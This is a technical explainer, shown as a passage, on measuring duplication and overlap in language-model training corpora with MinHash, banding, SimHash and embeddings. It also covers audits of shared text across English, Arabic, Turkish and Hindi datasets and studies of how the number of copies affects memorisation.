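A small edit lowers the similarity between two versions of a document much more when the document is short. A page of 200 words has 196 five-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters the five shingles that contain it, so the two versions share 191 shingles out of 201, and their similarity is 0.95. A notice of 30 words has 26 shingles. The same change leaves 21 shared out of 31, a similarity of 0.68, which is below the thresholds of 0.75 or 0.8 that builders generally use. Changing two words that are far enough apart lowers the notice's similarity to 0.44.

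### Why a MinHash signature estimates similarity

Storing and comparing full sets of shingles would be far too slow. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each set with a short list of numbers called a signature. Each number is the smallest result from applying a hash function to every shingle in the document, with a different hash function used for each number.

The entries are useful because the probability that two documents have the same smallest hash equals their Jaccard similarity. *DafnyBench* (2024), which describes the algorithm in an appendix, gives a version of the following argument. Suppose two documents contain 10 distinct shingles between them and share six of these. A good hash function gives the 10 shingles random numbers, so each is equally likely to get the smallest. If one of the six shared shingles gets it, that number is the minimum for both documents,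 and their entries agree. If one of the other four gets it, only one document contains that shingle, so the entries differ. The entries therefore agree with probability 6/10, which is the Jaccard similarity.

One entry gives a yes or a no. The share of agreeing entries in a signature of *k* numbers estimates *J* with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{k}}$$

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, used 64 hash functions. For two pages with a similarity of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated similarity is 0.0625. Halving this error takes four times as many hash functions.

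### The banding formula

Signatures make each comparison fast, but as *LSHBloom* points out, comparing every pair still takes time that grows with the square of the number of documents. Banding avoids this by dividing each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers each and comparing only documents that agree on all the numbers in at least one band. A program can find these documents by turning each band into a single key and looking for equal keys, just as it would look for exact duplicates.

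The probability that banding catches a pair with similarity *s* follows in four steps:

1. The two documents agree on any one number with probability *s*.
2. They agree on all *r* numbers in a band with probability $s^r$, so they fail to match on that band with probability $1-s^r$.
3. They fail to match on every one of the *b* bands with probability $(1-s^r)^b$.
4. They match on at least one band with probability

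$$P(s) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

(Some papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, use *b* and *r* the other way round.)

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 bands of eight. If two documents have a similarity of 0.8, each band matches with probability $0.8^8 = 0.168$. The chance that no band matches is $0.832^{14} = 0.076$, so banding catches the pair with probability 0.92. At a similarity of 0.7, each band matches with probability 0.058, and the probability of catching the pair falls to 0.56. At 0.5, it is only 0.05.

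Plotted against similarity, the formula gives an S-shaped curve, and the choice of *b* and *r* sets where it rises and how steeply. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose builders used the same 9,000 hash functions per document as Lee and colleagues, in 450 bands of 20. The MinHash experiments in *DataComp-LM* used 1,395, in 93 bands of 15, which the team chose to imitate the curve for 9,000 at lower cost. The formula gives these probabilities of catching a pair:

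| Similarity | FineWeb, 14 × 8 | DCLM experiments, 93 × 15 | RefinedWeb, 450 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 36% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 96% | 99.5% |

Penedo and colleagues accepted the shallower curve because it saved so much computing. The choice is harder for an audit, because two auditors who both report looking for documents "at least 75% similar" can flag very different numbers of pairs at a similarity of 0.7. A large corpus may well contain more pairs at that level than at 0.8.

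With SimHash, a different kind of fingerprint, banding can find every pair of fingerprints that differ in no more than a chosen number of bits. Each word or phrase in a text contributes a 0 or 1 to every bit of the fingerprint, and each bit takes the more common value, so similar texts get fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning up text from scanned books, applied SimHash to 1.4 billion paragraphs. It counts two paragraphs as duplicates if their 128-bit fingerprints differ in at most five bits, and it divides each fingerprint into six bands. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so every duplicate pair has at least one identical band and banding cannot miss it. The search fits in 48 GB of memory. It can still miss near copies, because two paragraphs can share most of their wording and have fingerprints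 that differ in more than five bits.

### Verification and clusters

Some pairs that match on a band are not very similar, so a careful builder computes the real similarity of each matching pair. The Somali corpus uses 16 bands of four, a deliberately loose setting that, by the formula, catches more than 99.9% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 but also 64% of pairs at 0.5. The pipeline then calculates the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and counts only those at 0.8 or above as duplicates. It removed 113,896 of about 1.08 million documents, or 10.6%.

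After confirming that a pair's Jaccard similarity was above 0.8, Lee and colleagues also computed the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one document into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer document, subtracted the result from 1, and required a score above 0.8. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this score takes account of the order of the whole text. Penedo and colleagues skipped verification and treated every match on a band as a duplicate.

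Builders then group the matching pairs, usually by treating each document as a point and each pair as a line between two points. Documents linked by these lines, directly or through other documents, form a connected component, and the builder keeps one document from each. FineWeb keeps a random one, while Olmo 3 keeps the one with the latest crawl date.

If document A resembles B and B resembles C, A may still not resemble C. Suppose a news site updates a page ten times, and each update replaces a tenth of the original shingles. Each version shares 90% of its shingles with the next, which gives a similarity of 0.82, and FineWeb's settings would catch such a pair 96% of the time. The first and last versions share no shingles. But if banding catches every consecutive pair, all eleven versions end up in one cluster and the builder deletes ten of them. A builder who keeps the latest version therefore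 deletes the first. Verification doesn't prevent this, because consecutive versions really are near-duplicates.

Most clusters are too small for long chains. Lee and colleagues found 1.8 million near-duplicate clusters in C4 that were single pairs, but 280 clusters had more than 5,000 documents, and the largest had 250,933. Clusters that large probably contain a lot of boilerplate that links otherwise different pages. *Olmo 3* ran MinHash again on clusters of 500 or more documents, using 200 bands of 31 hashes. By the formula, these settings catch only 18% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8, so they break many of the weaker links.

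Yang and colleagues avoid building clusters, because common boilerplate would make some of them enormous. Their system looks at one band at a time, keeps the first document with each key and marks the others for removal. This saves a lot of memory but doesn't fully solve the problem of chains. If the eleven versions of the news page were stored in order, each later version would match the one before it, and only the first would survive.

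Splitting the corpus before running MinHash leaves copies behind, as it does with suffix arrays. Olmo 3 ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the web pool. If it assigned documents to the parts at random, a page with 100 near-copies would typically have had about 31 left, one in nearly every part. The 9.8 billion documents that remained may therefore still include many near-duplicates.

### What GPUs changed

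MinHash repeats simple arithmetic a vast number of times, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). SlimPajama used a tool that ran on ordinary processors. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that a corrected version of that tool took almost six hours to process the 100 GB RealNews dataset on 64 processor cores. SEDD's own software took 135 seconds on four GPUs, 158 times as fast. It was also 7.8 times as fast as NVIDIA's GPU tool.

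SEDD deduplicated the 1.2 trillion tokens of RedPajama in 2.9 hours on 32 V100 GPUs. Part of its speed gain comes from a hash function that reuses its result for one shingle to hash the next, and part comes from streaming data continuously to the GPUs instead of first sorting it on disk. The V100 dates from 2017, so newer hardware should be faster.

SEDD loses little accuracy for its extra speed. On a test set of a million documents, small enough to compare all signatures directly, that comparison found 289,229 near-duplicates. SEDD found 97% of them and flagged about 1,900 documents that the direct comparison had not.

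Memory was the other obstacle. A standard MinHash table has to stay in memory, and Yang and colleagues found that it grew past 900 GiB after 174 million documents. Their system needs 128 bytes of disk space per document and processed the keys of a billion documents in an hour and 45 minutes. A university department can now run a near-duplicate audit that once needed a large cluster and days of work.

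### Searching by meaning

Two texts can have the same content without sharing any five-word sequence. To find such semantic duplicates, an auditor needs embeddings, which are vectors of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes, one for each document. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The auditor then looks for pairs of vectors with a small angle between them. Comparing all pairs would again take too much computation, so the search uses an index that links each vector to some of its neighbours and finds most, but not all, of the closest ones.

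Embedding documents takes much more computation than MinHash. Even a small embedding model, with 100 million parameters, needs about 200 million arithmetic operations per token. Embedding RedPajama's 1.2 trillion tokens would therefore take 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1,300 hours on one V100 that sustains 50 trillion operations a second. SEDD's entire run took about 93 GPU-hours. Storing the vectors also takes a lot of memory. Yang and colleagues tested an index of this type as a stand-in for another deduplication system, and it took up 1,043 GiB by the time it held 449 million vectors. At that rate, the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool would need over 20 TB.

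Embedding similarity also has no obvious threshold. A Jaccard similarity of 0.8 has a definite meaning in terms of shared wording, whereas the angle between two embeddings depends on the model that made them. Two reporters' independent accounts of the same football match may have closer embeddings than an article and its translation. Embedding search is most practical when one side of the comparison is small, such as a few thousand test questions. Counts of repetition across a whole corpus depend so heavily on the model and threshold that two audits would be hard to compare.

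### What each method misses

The methods fail on different kinds of copy. If the quotation in the table is 200 words long and appears on two pages of 1,000 words each, the pages share 196 of their 1,796 shingles, a similarity of 0.11. FineWeb's settings would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching such a pair.

| Kind of copy | Document hash | Suffix array, 50 tokens | MinHash, 14 × 8 | Embeddings of whole pages |
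|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word quotation in a new page | Missed | Found | Missed | Usually missed |
| 200-word template, one word changed | Missed | Found, on both sides of the change | Found | Found |
| 30-word template, one word changed | Missed | Missed | Found about half the time | Found |
| Translation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found, if the model knows both languages |

The usual combination of a document hash, MinHash and a suffix array misses short templates and all translations. Elazar and colleagues found some of these templates with a much simpler method, plotting how many documents in each corpus had each exact length in characters. The curve should be smooth, so a spike suggests that a program wrote the pages. C4 has no exact duplicates, but spikes in its curve revealed clusters of near-identical pages, including a phone-lookup site with a separate page for every number.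 In The Pile, nearly 1% of documents are exactly 8,194 characters long. These are machine-generated mathematics exercises cut to a fixed length.

### How much repetition audits have found

The Pile has the highest rate of exact duplication of the ten corpora in the WIMBD audit. Of its 211 million documents, 139 million, or 66%, have at least one exact copy. Much of this duplication is deliberate, because the builders included some sources more than once to give them more weight. The 66% counts every document in a group of duplicates, including the one that a builder would keep. The 139 million documents contain 64.6 million distinct texts, so removing the surplus copies would delete about 74 million documents, or 35% of the corpus. A duplicated text appears 2.2 times on average, and the most frequent appears about 3,800 times.

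About half the documents in RedPajama are exact duplicates by the same count. The most frequent text, with 214,000 copies, is a nearly empty template for entries about plant names. In OSCAR, a notice that begins "In order to login you must be registered" occurs 1.8 million times and makes up 0.4% of all documents. Many of the most frequent duplicates are automatic messages that websites send when they refuse a crawler. These add nothing useful to a corpus and are easy to remove once counted. The same analyses can also reveal mistakes in the pipeline, as when the Dolma team used them to find bugs in its first attempt at deduplication.

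Deduplication removed 49% of RedPajama to make SlimPajama, which still contains many altered copies. This figure does not confirm the WIMBD count because the two measure different things. WIMBD counted all documents with exact copies, including the one worth keeping from each set, while the SlimPajama figure covers only what was removed, including near-duplicates.

Lee and colleagues applied two methods to the same four datasets, which makes it possible to see how much the method matters. One column in the table gives the share of training documents with a near-duplicate, and the other gives the share of tokens that lie in a repeated 50-token passage:

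| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark (single sentences from news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The news sentences have a larger share of near-duplicates than C4, but the smallest share of repeated passages of the four datasets, because 90% of them are shorter than 50 tokens and can't contain a match. Even with a single method, the result depends on how a duplicate is defined. SEDD flagged 27.2 million of the 365 million documents in C4, or 7.5%, which is more than twice the share that Lee and colleagues found. Their extra edit-distance check probably explains part of the difference.

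The share of near copies also depends heavily on the type of source. MinHash removed 23% of the Olmo 3 web pages left after exact deduplication, but only 2.3% of the academic PDFs in the same corpus. The settings differed slightly, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Websites often republish articles with new headers, which rarely happens with papers.

The figure also depends on how much of the corpus the auditor searches at once. Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens of filtered text from 96 snapshots. Deduplicating each snapshot separately removed 44% of the tokens and left 20 trillion. Deduplicating across all the snapshots removed 89% and left 4 trillion. They built FineWeb from the 20-trillion-token version because models trained on it did better. Because this version keeps copies from different snapshots, a page that stayed online unchanged for years can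 appear in FineWeb dozens of times.

Auditors who search only a random sample will find far too little repetition. If a text occurs twice in the corpus, a 1% sample has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of including both copies. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document occurs exactly 100 times. In a random sample of a billion tokens, almost every document appeared to be unique. To measure repetition properly, auditors have to search the whole corpus for copies, either of every document or of a sample of documents.

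## How much text do different datasets share?

Two datasets can each be free of duplicates and still share many documents, because most open corpora start from the same Common Crawl snapshots. An auditor can measure this overlap by labelling each document with its dataset, pooling the datasets, and searching the pool with the methods used to find duplicates within one corpus. The labels then show which copies come from different datasets.

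### Overlap has a direction

The directional overlap of dataset A with dataset B is the share of A that also occurs in B:

$$O(A \to B) = \frac{\text{documents in } A \text{ with a match in } B}{\text{documents in } A}$$

The overlap of dataset A with dataset B is the amount they share divided by the size of A. The overlap of B with A is the same amount divided by the size of B, so the two figures differ whenever the datasets share text but differ in size. If a collection of one million documents lies wholly inside a collection of 100 million, the overlap is 100% of the smaller collection and 1% of the larger.

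*FinGPT* (2023), which describes a family of Finnish language models, reports the URL overlap between two Finnish datasets made from Common Crawl as a share of each dataset. CC-Fi, which the FinGPT team built, contains 65% of the URLs in mC4-Fi, the Finnish part of an older multilingual corpus, and mC4-Fi contains 29% of the URLs in CC-Fi. Both percentages describe the same set of shared URLs, so CC-Fi must have about 65/29, or 2.2, times as many URLs as mC4-Fi. When overlap is measured by near-duplicates, this calculation gives only an approximate size ratio, because one document in one dataset can match several in the other.

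The text two datasets share can be a different percentage of each, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) compares two collections of web text in seven South Slavic languages, crawled two to three years apart with nearly the same software. On average, 18% of the texts in the newer collection also occur in the older one, and 27% of the texts in the older collection also occur in the newer one. The newer collection has 46% more texts, which fits the ratio of the two percentages. However, the paper's prose gives the share of the older collection that reappears as around 20%, which is closer to the 18% for the newer collection.

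### Matching by URL and matching by text

The quickest way to compare two web datasets is to match their URLs, which requires only the metadata. In the South Slavic collections, the share of URLs in common was a good guide to the share of texts in common, with a correlation of 0.91 across the seven languages. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, with both overlaps in per cent:

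$$\text{text overlap} = 1.35 + 1.22 \times \text{URL overlap}$$

A URL overlap of 15% would therefore suggest a text overlap of about 20%. The higher figure is plausible because the same text often appears at several URLs. But the formula is based on only seven data points, all from one pipeline.

The corpus of German university websites, RefinedGAW, provides a test on different data. Idahl and colleagues looked for its web pages in the German part of FineWeb2 and for its PDFs in the German part of FinePDFs, a collection of PDFs from Common Crawl. They matched documents in three ways:

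| Share of RefinedGAW with a match | Web pages | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Same URL | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| Same text, ignoring case, punctuation and accents | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| Possible near-duplicate by MinHash | 5.1% | 8.1% |

The South Slavic formula predicts a text overlap of 4.8% for web pages, close to the 5.1% that MinHash found. For PDFs it predicts 13.2%, which is much too high.

The likely reason is that two projects rarely extract the same text from a PDF. Even when Idahl and colleagues reran their own text-recognition pipeline on byte-identical files, the output matched the stored text exactly only 36% of the time. A search for identical text therefore misses nearly all the PDFs the two datasets share, and even MinHash finds fewer than comparing URLs does.

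URL matching also misses texts that have moved to a new URL, and it counts a page as shared even if its text has changed. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to fetch a sample of the web pages in their archive, which goes back to 2012. About 36% were still available, and about a quarter of those had text with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more to the archived version.

The same page can also have different text in two datasets that both come from Common Crawl. *FinGPT* sampled 100,000 URLs that occur in both of the Finnish datasets mC4-Fi and CC-Fi, and compared the five-word sequences in the two versions of each page. On average, the CC-Fi version contained 73% of the sequences in the mC4-Fi version, and the mC4-Fi version contained 84% of those in the CC-Fi version. A pair with this average overlap would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.64, and FineWeb's MinHash settings would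 catch only one in three such pairs. In practice, some pairs are probably identical and others have little in common.

Exact text matching can miss almost all of the overlap between datasets. Elazar and colleagues found that C4, mC4-en and OSCAR all share 6.8 million URLs but only 12,854 identical texts. Exact matches with C4 make up only 0.04% of the documents in mC4-en, although the crawl data behind mC4-en includes all the crawl data behind C4. The share would be about 9% if mC4-en contained all of C4. The dataset peS2o is a cleaned version of the academic-paper collection S2ORC, but the two have no identical documents because the cleaning changed the format of the paper sections.

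### Pooling Arabic, Turkish and Hindi datasets

The most detailed overlap audit covers languages other than English. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, pooled seven Arabic datasets, five Turkish ones and six Hindi ones. Four sources recur in all three languages: FineWeb2, the multilingual edition of C4, HPLT 2.0 (a European web corpus) and CulturaX, which merges the multilingual C4 with OSCAR. The researchers proceeded as follows:

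1. Filter each dataset with rules suited to the language, to remove spam, code, very short documents and text in the wrong script.
2. Pool the documents and keep each one's source label.
3. Run MinHash on five-character shingles, using FineWeb's 14 bands of eight, and accept pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8.
4. Group the pairs into clusters and keep whichever document comes first in the processing order.
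5. Count how many datasets each cluster spans.

The joint deduplication removed more than 40% of the tokens in every language:

| Language | Tokens in the pool | After joint deduplication | Removed | Distinct tokens found in two or more datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 300.9 billion | 177.8 billion | 41% | 54.1 billion |
| Turkish | 307.2 billion | 167.6 billion | 45% | 56.0 billion |
| Hindi | 130.3 billion | 76.2 billion | 42% | 27.1 billion |

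Alrashed and Orabona conclude that over 40% of the tokens in major Arabic web corpora are duplicated between sources. But their 41% figure also includes documents repeated within one dataset, so it overstates how much text the datasets share. They also count how many datasets each text occurs in, which makes it possible to separate duplication between datasets from repetition within one.

### What happens when overlapping datasets are mixed

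Suppose a developer mixes the seven Arabic datasets without deduplicating them jointly. A text that occurs in three datasets then appears in the mix at least three times. Multiplying the distinct tokens by the number of datasets gives the amount of text the model would see:

| Datasets containing the text | Distinct tokens | Tokens in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.9 billion | 57.8 billion |
| 3 | 16.4 billion | 49.2 billion |
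| 4 | 7.1 billion | 28.4 billion |
| 5 | 1.3 billion | 6.5 billion |
| 6 | 0.03 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Total | about 54 billion | about 142 billion |

About 54 billion distinct tokens become about 142 billion. By the same calculation, 56 billion Turkish tokens become about 161 billion, and 26 billion Hindi tokens become about 76 billion.

For Arabic, sharing between datasets accounts for 142 − 54 = 88 billion surplus tokens, or 29% of the pool. Joint deduplication removed 123 billion, so the other 35 billion must be mostly copies within single datasets. The duplicated share of the pool therefore depends on what is counted. About 47% of the pool's tokens have a copy in another dataset, 41% are removed by deduplication, and 29% are surplus copies caused by overlap between datasets.

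Deduplicating each dataset separately would have removed the 35 billion tokens of internal copies but left the copies shared between datasets. Texts that appear in more than one dataset make up only 30% of the distinct Arabic text, but they would have filled 53% of the remaining pool of about 266 billion tokens. A developer who relies on the deduplication already done by each dataset's builders will still train on many texts two to five times, which makes those texts more likely to be memorised.

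### Why a dataset's survival rate is not its share of unique text

Alrashed and Orabona also report what percentage of each dataset's documents remained after joint deduplication, and they treat this survival rate as a measure of unique content. For Arabic, it ranges from 98.5% for FinePDFs to 53.1% for HPLT 2.0. But the survival rate depends on which copy of a shared document the program keeps. Suppose datasets A and B have 100 documents each, with 40 in common, so 60% of each dataset is unique. If the program processes A first and keeps its copies, A's survival rate is 100% and B's is 60%. If it processes B first, the rates are reversed.

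The paper's appendix gives the number of matched texts per dataset, from which one can calculate a better measure. The last column below is a minimum, because several documents in one dataset may match the same text elsewhere:

| Arabic dataset | Documents before | Survived | Also found in another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs | 0.7 million | 98.5% | 1% |
| ArabicWeb24 | 36.8 million | 93.8% | 28% |
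| CulturaX | 68.1 million | 65.0% | 51% |
| C4 (multilingual) | 44.9 million | 59.8% | 53% |
| ClusterLab | 11.6 million | 56.1% | 3% |
| FineWeb2 | 57.2 million | 56.0% | 56% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 64.1 million | 53.1% | 37% |

At least 28% of ArabicWeb24, a web corpus built specifically for Arabic, also occurs in other datasets, although its survival rate makes it look almost entirely unique. The program probably processed it early and therefore kept its copies. ClusterLab's dataset lost 5.1 million documents but shares only about 0.3 million texts with the other datasets, so nearly all its losses must come from internal duplicates. HPLT 2.0 has the lowest survival rate, yet it shares a smaller proportion of its text than CulturaX does.

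To measure uniqueness, an auditor should count the documents whose cluster contains only one source label. That figure doesn't change with the processing order.

### What English corpora share

Some English corpora overlap because one was used to build another. Elazar and colleagues found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama come from C4, which RedPajama includes. This is consistent with their sizes, since RedPajama has about 690 million distinct texts and C4 has 365 million. Half of the distinct documents in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, also occur in The Pile, which used it as a source. Code datasets overlap too, since they all draw on GitHub. The Pile, RedPajama and the code collection The Stack have 592,364 texts in common.

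These figures count only identical texts, so they are minimum estimates. *Zyda* (2024) describes a corpus combined from several open English datasets and reports many duplicate documents across them. It also notes that Dolma's builders did not deduplicate its components against one another.

The successor to that corpus gives a better estimate of near-duplicate overlap. Tokpanov, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda-2*, combined four datasets: DCLM-Baseline, the Common Crawl part of Dolma, the first Zyda corpus, and FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. They ranked the datasets and, when a text occurred in several, kept it only in the highest-ranked one. The table lists them in that order:

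| Dataset | Tokens before | After cross-deduplication | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.319 trillion | 1.319 trillion | 0% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.850 trillion | 3.348 trillion | 13% |
| Zyda-1 | 1.056 trillion | 0.937 trillion | 11% |
| Dolma (Common Crawl part) | 1.209 trillion | 0.969 trillion | 20% |
| Total | 7.434 trillion | 6.573 trillion | 12% |

FineWeb-Edu lost nothing because the rule kept its copy of any shared text, so the lack of loss doesn't show that its text is unique. For the other datasets, the loss shows how much of their text also occurs in the datasets ranked above them. Dolma ranked last, so the 20% it lost is roughly the share of its text that occurs in any of the other three datasets. DCLM-Baseline's 13% loss measures only its overlap with FineWeb-Edu, because it kept text that it shared only with the two lower-ranked datasets.

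The 13% refers to a larger version of FineWeb-Edu than the one in the table, with a lower quality threshold. The team cut this version down after comparing the datasets, so it removed some texts from DCLM-Baseline as duplicates of FineWeb-Edu pages that it later discarded too.

Zyphra, the company behind the corpus, gives a different total in its blog post *Building Zyda-2, a 5 Trillion Token High-Quality Dataset, with NVIDIA NeMo Curator*, where it reports that cross-deduplication removed about 32% of the tokens. This is probably a mistake, because 32% is the combined loss from deduplication and a later quality filter, after which 5.068 trillion tokens remained.

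The 12% for English and the 41% for Arabic are not comparable. Zyphra removed only copies that spanned several datasets, while the Arabic figure includes copies within a single dataset. Counting those would have made the English figure much higher, since Tokpanov and colleagues found that about 80% of both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu consisted of internal duplicates. The English search was also much stricter. It used eight bands of 16 hashes, which by the banding formula detect only 20% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8, compared with 92% for the settings in the Arabic study. It also used shingles of 25 characters instead of five, so a small edit lowered the similarity of two texts much more.

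### Datasets with little in common

RefinedGAW has very little overlap with general web corpora. Idahl and colleagues compared its German documents with the German parts of FineWeb2 and FinePDFs and with German Commons, a collection of openly licensed texts. For 88% of the documents, MinHash returned no possible match in any of the three.

The true overlap could be lower or higher than the remaining 12%. Idahl and colleagues checked samples of the possible matches that were not identical, and only 67% of the web page matches and 59% of the PDF matches reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. But banding also misses some real near-duplicates. The measured overlap also depends on the definition of a German document. When the researchers kept only web pages that their language classifier labelled as German with a score of at least 0.8, the share with a possible match in FineWeb2 rose from 11% to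 17%. Most of the corpus appears to be new under either definition, probably because its crawler goes deep into university websites while Common Crawl only samples them.

The evidence for *Common Corpus* is more limited. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including old books, government documents and scientific papers. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names overlapped. This check leaves out FineWeb's smaller websites, which may hold most of its text, as they do in C4, and it would miss a public-domain book that a different website had republished. Low overlap is still plausible because Langlais and colleagues collected the full PDFs of scientific papers, while a general crawl mostly finds the web pages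 with the abstracts.

Two crawls of the same websites can also differ greatly if enough time passes between them. In the South Slavic collections, only 14% of the newer Bulgarian texts were in the older crawl. University websites seem to change more slowly. In the June 2025 crawl for RefinedGAW, about 60% of the web-page tokens and 92% of the PDF tokens came from texts that had already appeared in an earlier crawl. But that comparison covers 25 earlier crawls instead of one, which gives each text more chances to match.

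### Is overlap waste or a sign of quality?

Overlap is wasteful because several groups download and clean the same pages, and developers who combine the resulting datasets train on the duplicates. Alrashed and Orabona propose that overlap can also indicate quality. Each group filters its pages, so a page that several groups kept has passed several filters. If the filters make different mistakes, a bad page is less likely to pass all of them. The number of datasets containing a text would then be a measure of its quality. Joint deduplication provides that number with almost no extra computation, whereas Alrashed and Orabona estimate that scoring 300 billion tokens with a quality classifier would take about 8,000 GPU-hours.

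To test this, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens from each of several datasets. They then averaged the models' results on a set of benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Training data | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single dataset | 0.154 | 0.194 | 0.080 |
| All datasets, jointly deduplicated | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.089 |
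| Only texts found in two or more datasets | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.087 |

The shared texts beat the best single dataset in every language. But the second row is the better comparison for judging quality, because it pools the datasets without selecting for agreement. Compared with that row, the shared texts did better in Arabic, about the same in Turkish and slightly worse in Hindi. The differences are small and the models are tiny by current standards, so the results only weakly support the claim that agreement identifies better text.

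The filters are also less independent than the argument requires. CulturaX contains the multilingual C4, so a page's presence in both shows only that it survived a further round of cleaning, not that it passed two separate selections. C4 and CulturaX overlap more than any other pair of Arabic datasets. They share 9.2 billion tokens found in no other dataset, nearly a third of the Arabic text that occurs in exactly two datasets. A stricter test would count datasets with a common ancestor as one source.

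ArabicWeb24, the clearest exception to the rule, was the best single Arabic dataset although most of its text occurs in none of the others. When Alrashed and Orabona stopped counting it as a source, so that a text had to appear in two other datasets to qualify, the score for shared Arabic texts fell from 0.161 to 0.152. They conclude that agreement between datasets is a sufficient sign of quality but not a necessary one, since a careful team can find good pages that everyone else's filters discard. They suggest giving more weight to datasets that have performed well on their own.

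Repetition within a dataset is a much worse guide to quality. Tokpanov and colleagues found that the most repeated documents in DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu were mostly standard preambles and other website features. The largest cluster in DCLM-Baseline had about a million near-copies of a template that asks whether a website is safe. Counting datasets instead of copies partly avoids this problem, because a million copies in one dataset count as one source.

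Some developers nevertheless use the number of copies of a text to decide how often to train on it. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues kept one document from each cluster of near-duplicates, recorded the cluster's original size, and repeated some documents in training based on that size. This improved results even in languages where deduplication alone had made little or no difference.

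## How does the number of copies affect whether a model memorises a text?

A model is more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data, which is the main reason auditors count duplicates. The number of copies needed is much less certain and depends on the size of the model and the corpus, when in training the copies appear, and how the researcher tests for memorisation.

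### The first curves

Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to six billion parameters, all trained on The Pile. Because a random sample would have contained almost no highly repeated text, they sorted passages into bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 passages of each length from every band. They then ran the standard 50-token extraction test.

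The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. From there, the share they completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies *n*:

$$\text{share extractable} \approx a + b\log_{10} n$$

Going from 5 copies to 50 therefore added about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. The same kind of curve fitted prompt length and model size, and a tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.

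In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated a large amount of text from several models and counted how often each training sequence appeared. If a model recited its training data at random, doubling the number of copies of a sequence would double how often the model produced it. In the real models, the frequency rose faster than that, roughly as $n^s$, where *n* is the number of copies and *s* is above 1. If *s* were 2, for example, a sequence with ten times as many copies would appear a hundred times as often. The models very rarely produced a sequence that had only one copy in the training data.

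The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Carlini and colleagues' curve, which flattens as copies increase, shows the share of different passages that pass a test, and that share can't exceed 100%. Kandpal and colleagues' curve, which steepens, shows how often the model generates a passage, and this can keep growing long after the model has learned the passage well enough to pass.

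### Repeated text is often easy or famous text

Both studies used the copies already in the training data, so neither shows how adding copies of the same text would affect memorisation. Text that recurs hundreds of times on the web tends to be menus, licences and templates, which a model might complete correctly after seeing very few copies.

Carlini and colleagues found that more copies did not always mean more memorisation in T5, a family of models that learn by filling in words deleted from a passage. T5 memorised at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196 copies. When the researchers read the passages, they found that most of those with 138 to 158 copies consisted mainly of blank space.

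The GPT-Neo experiment partly controlled for text that is easy to guess by testing GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on different web pages, on the same sample. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of what GPT-Neo completed was not text that any model could guess. The control is only partial because a passage can be too hard for GPT-2 to complete and still be easier to memorise than the average passage.

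Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tried to remove the effect of a text's difficulty by comparing two model families with public training data, OLMo 2 and Pythia (trained on The Pile). For 747 sentences from six old novels, Nik Khah looked up the exact number of copies in each corpus, then measured each model's loss on the sentence, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. Both families are tested on the same sentences, so difficulty should largely cancel. If copies matter, the family whose corpus contains more copies of a sentence should have the lower loss on it.

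Among sentences from the same novel, the effect was barely visible. The correlation between extra copies and extra loss was −0.08 for the models with about seven billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For the pair with 12 and 13 billion parameters, it was −0.07 and not statistically significant. When Nik Khah compared whole novels, the correlation for the smaller pair was −0.94, but that figure comes from only six data points and could mean that one model family is better at predicting Herman Melville's prose. The result within novels is not strong evidence against an effect either, because the number of copies varies mostly between novels and little within each one.

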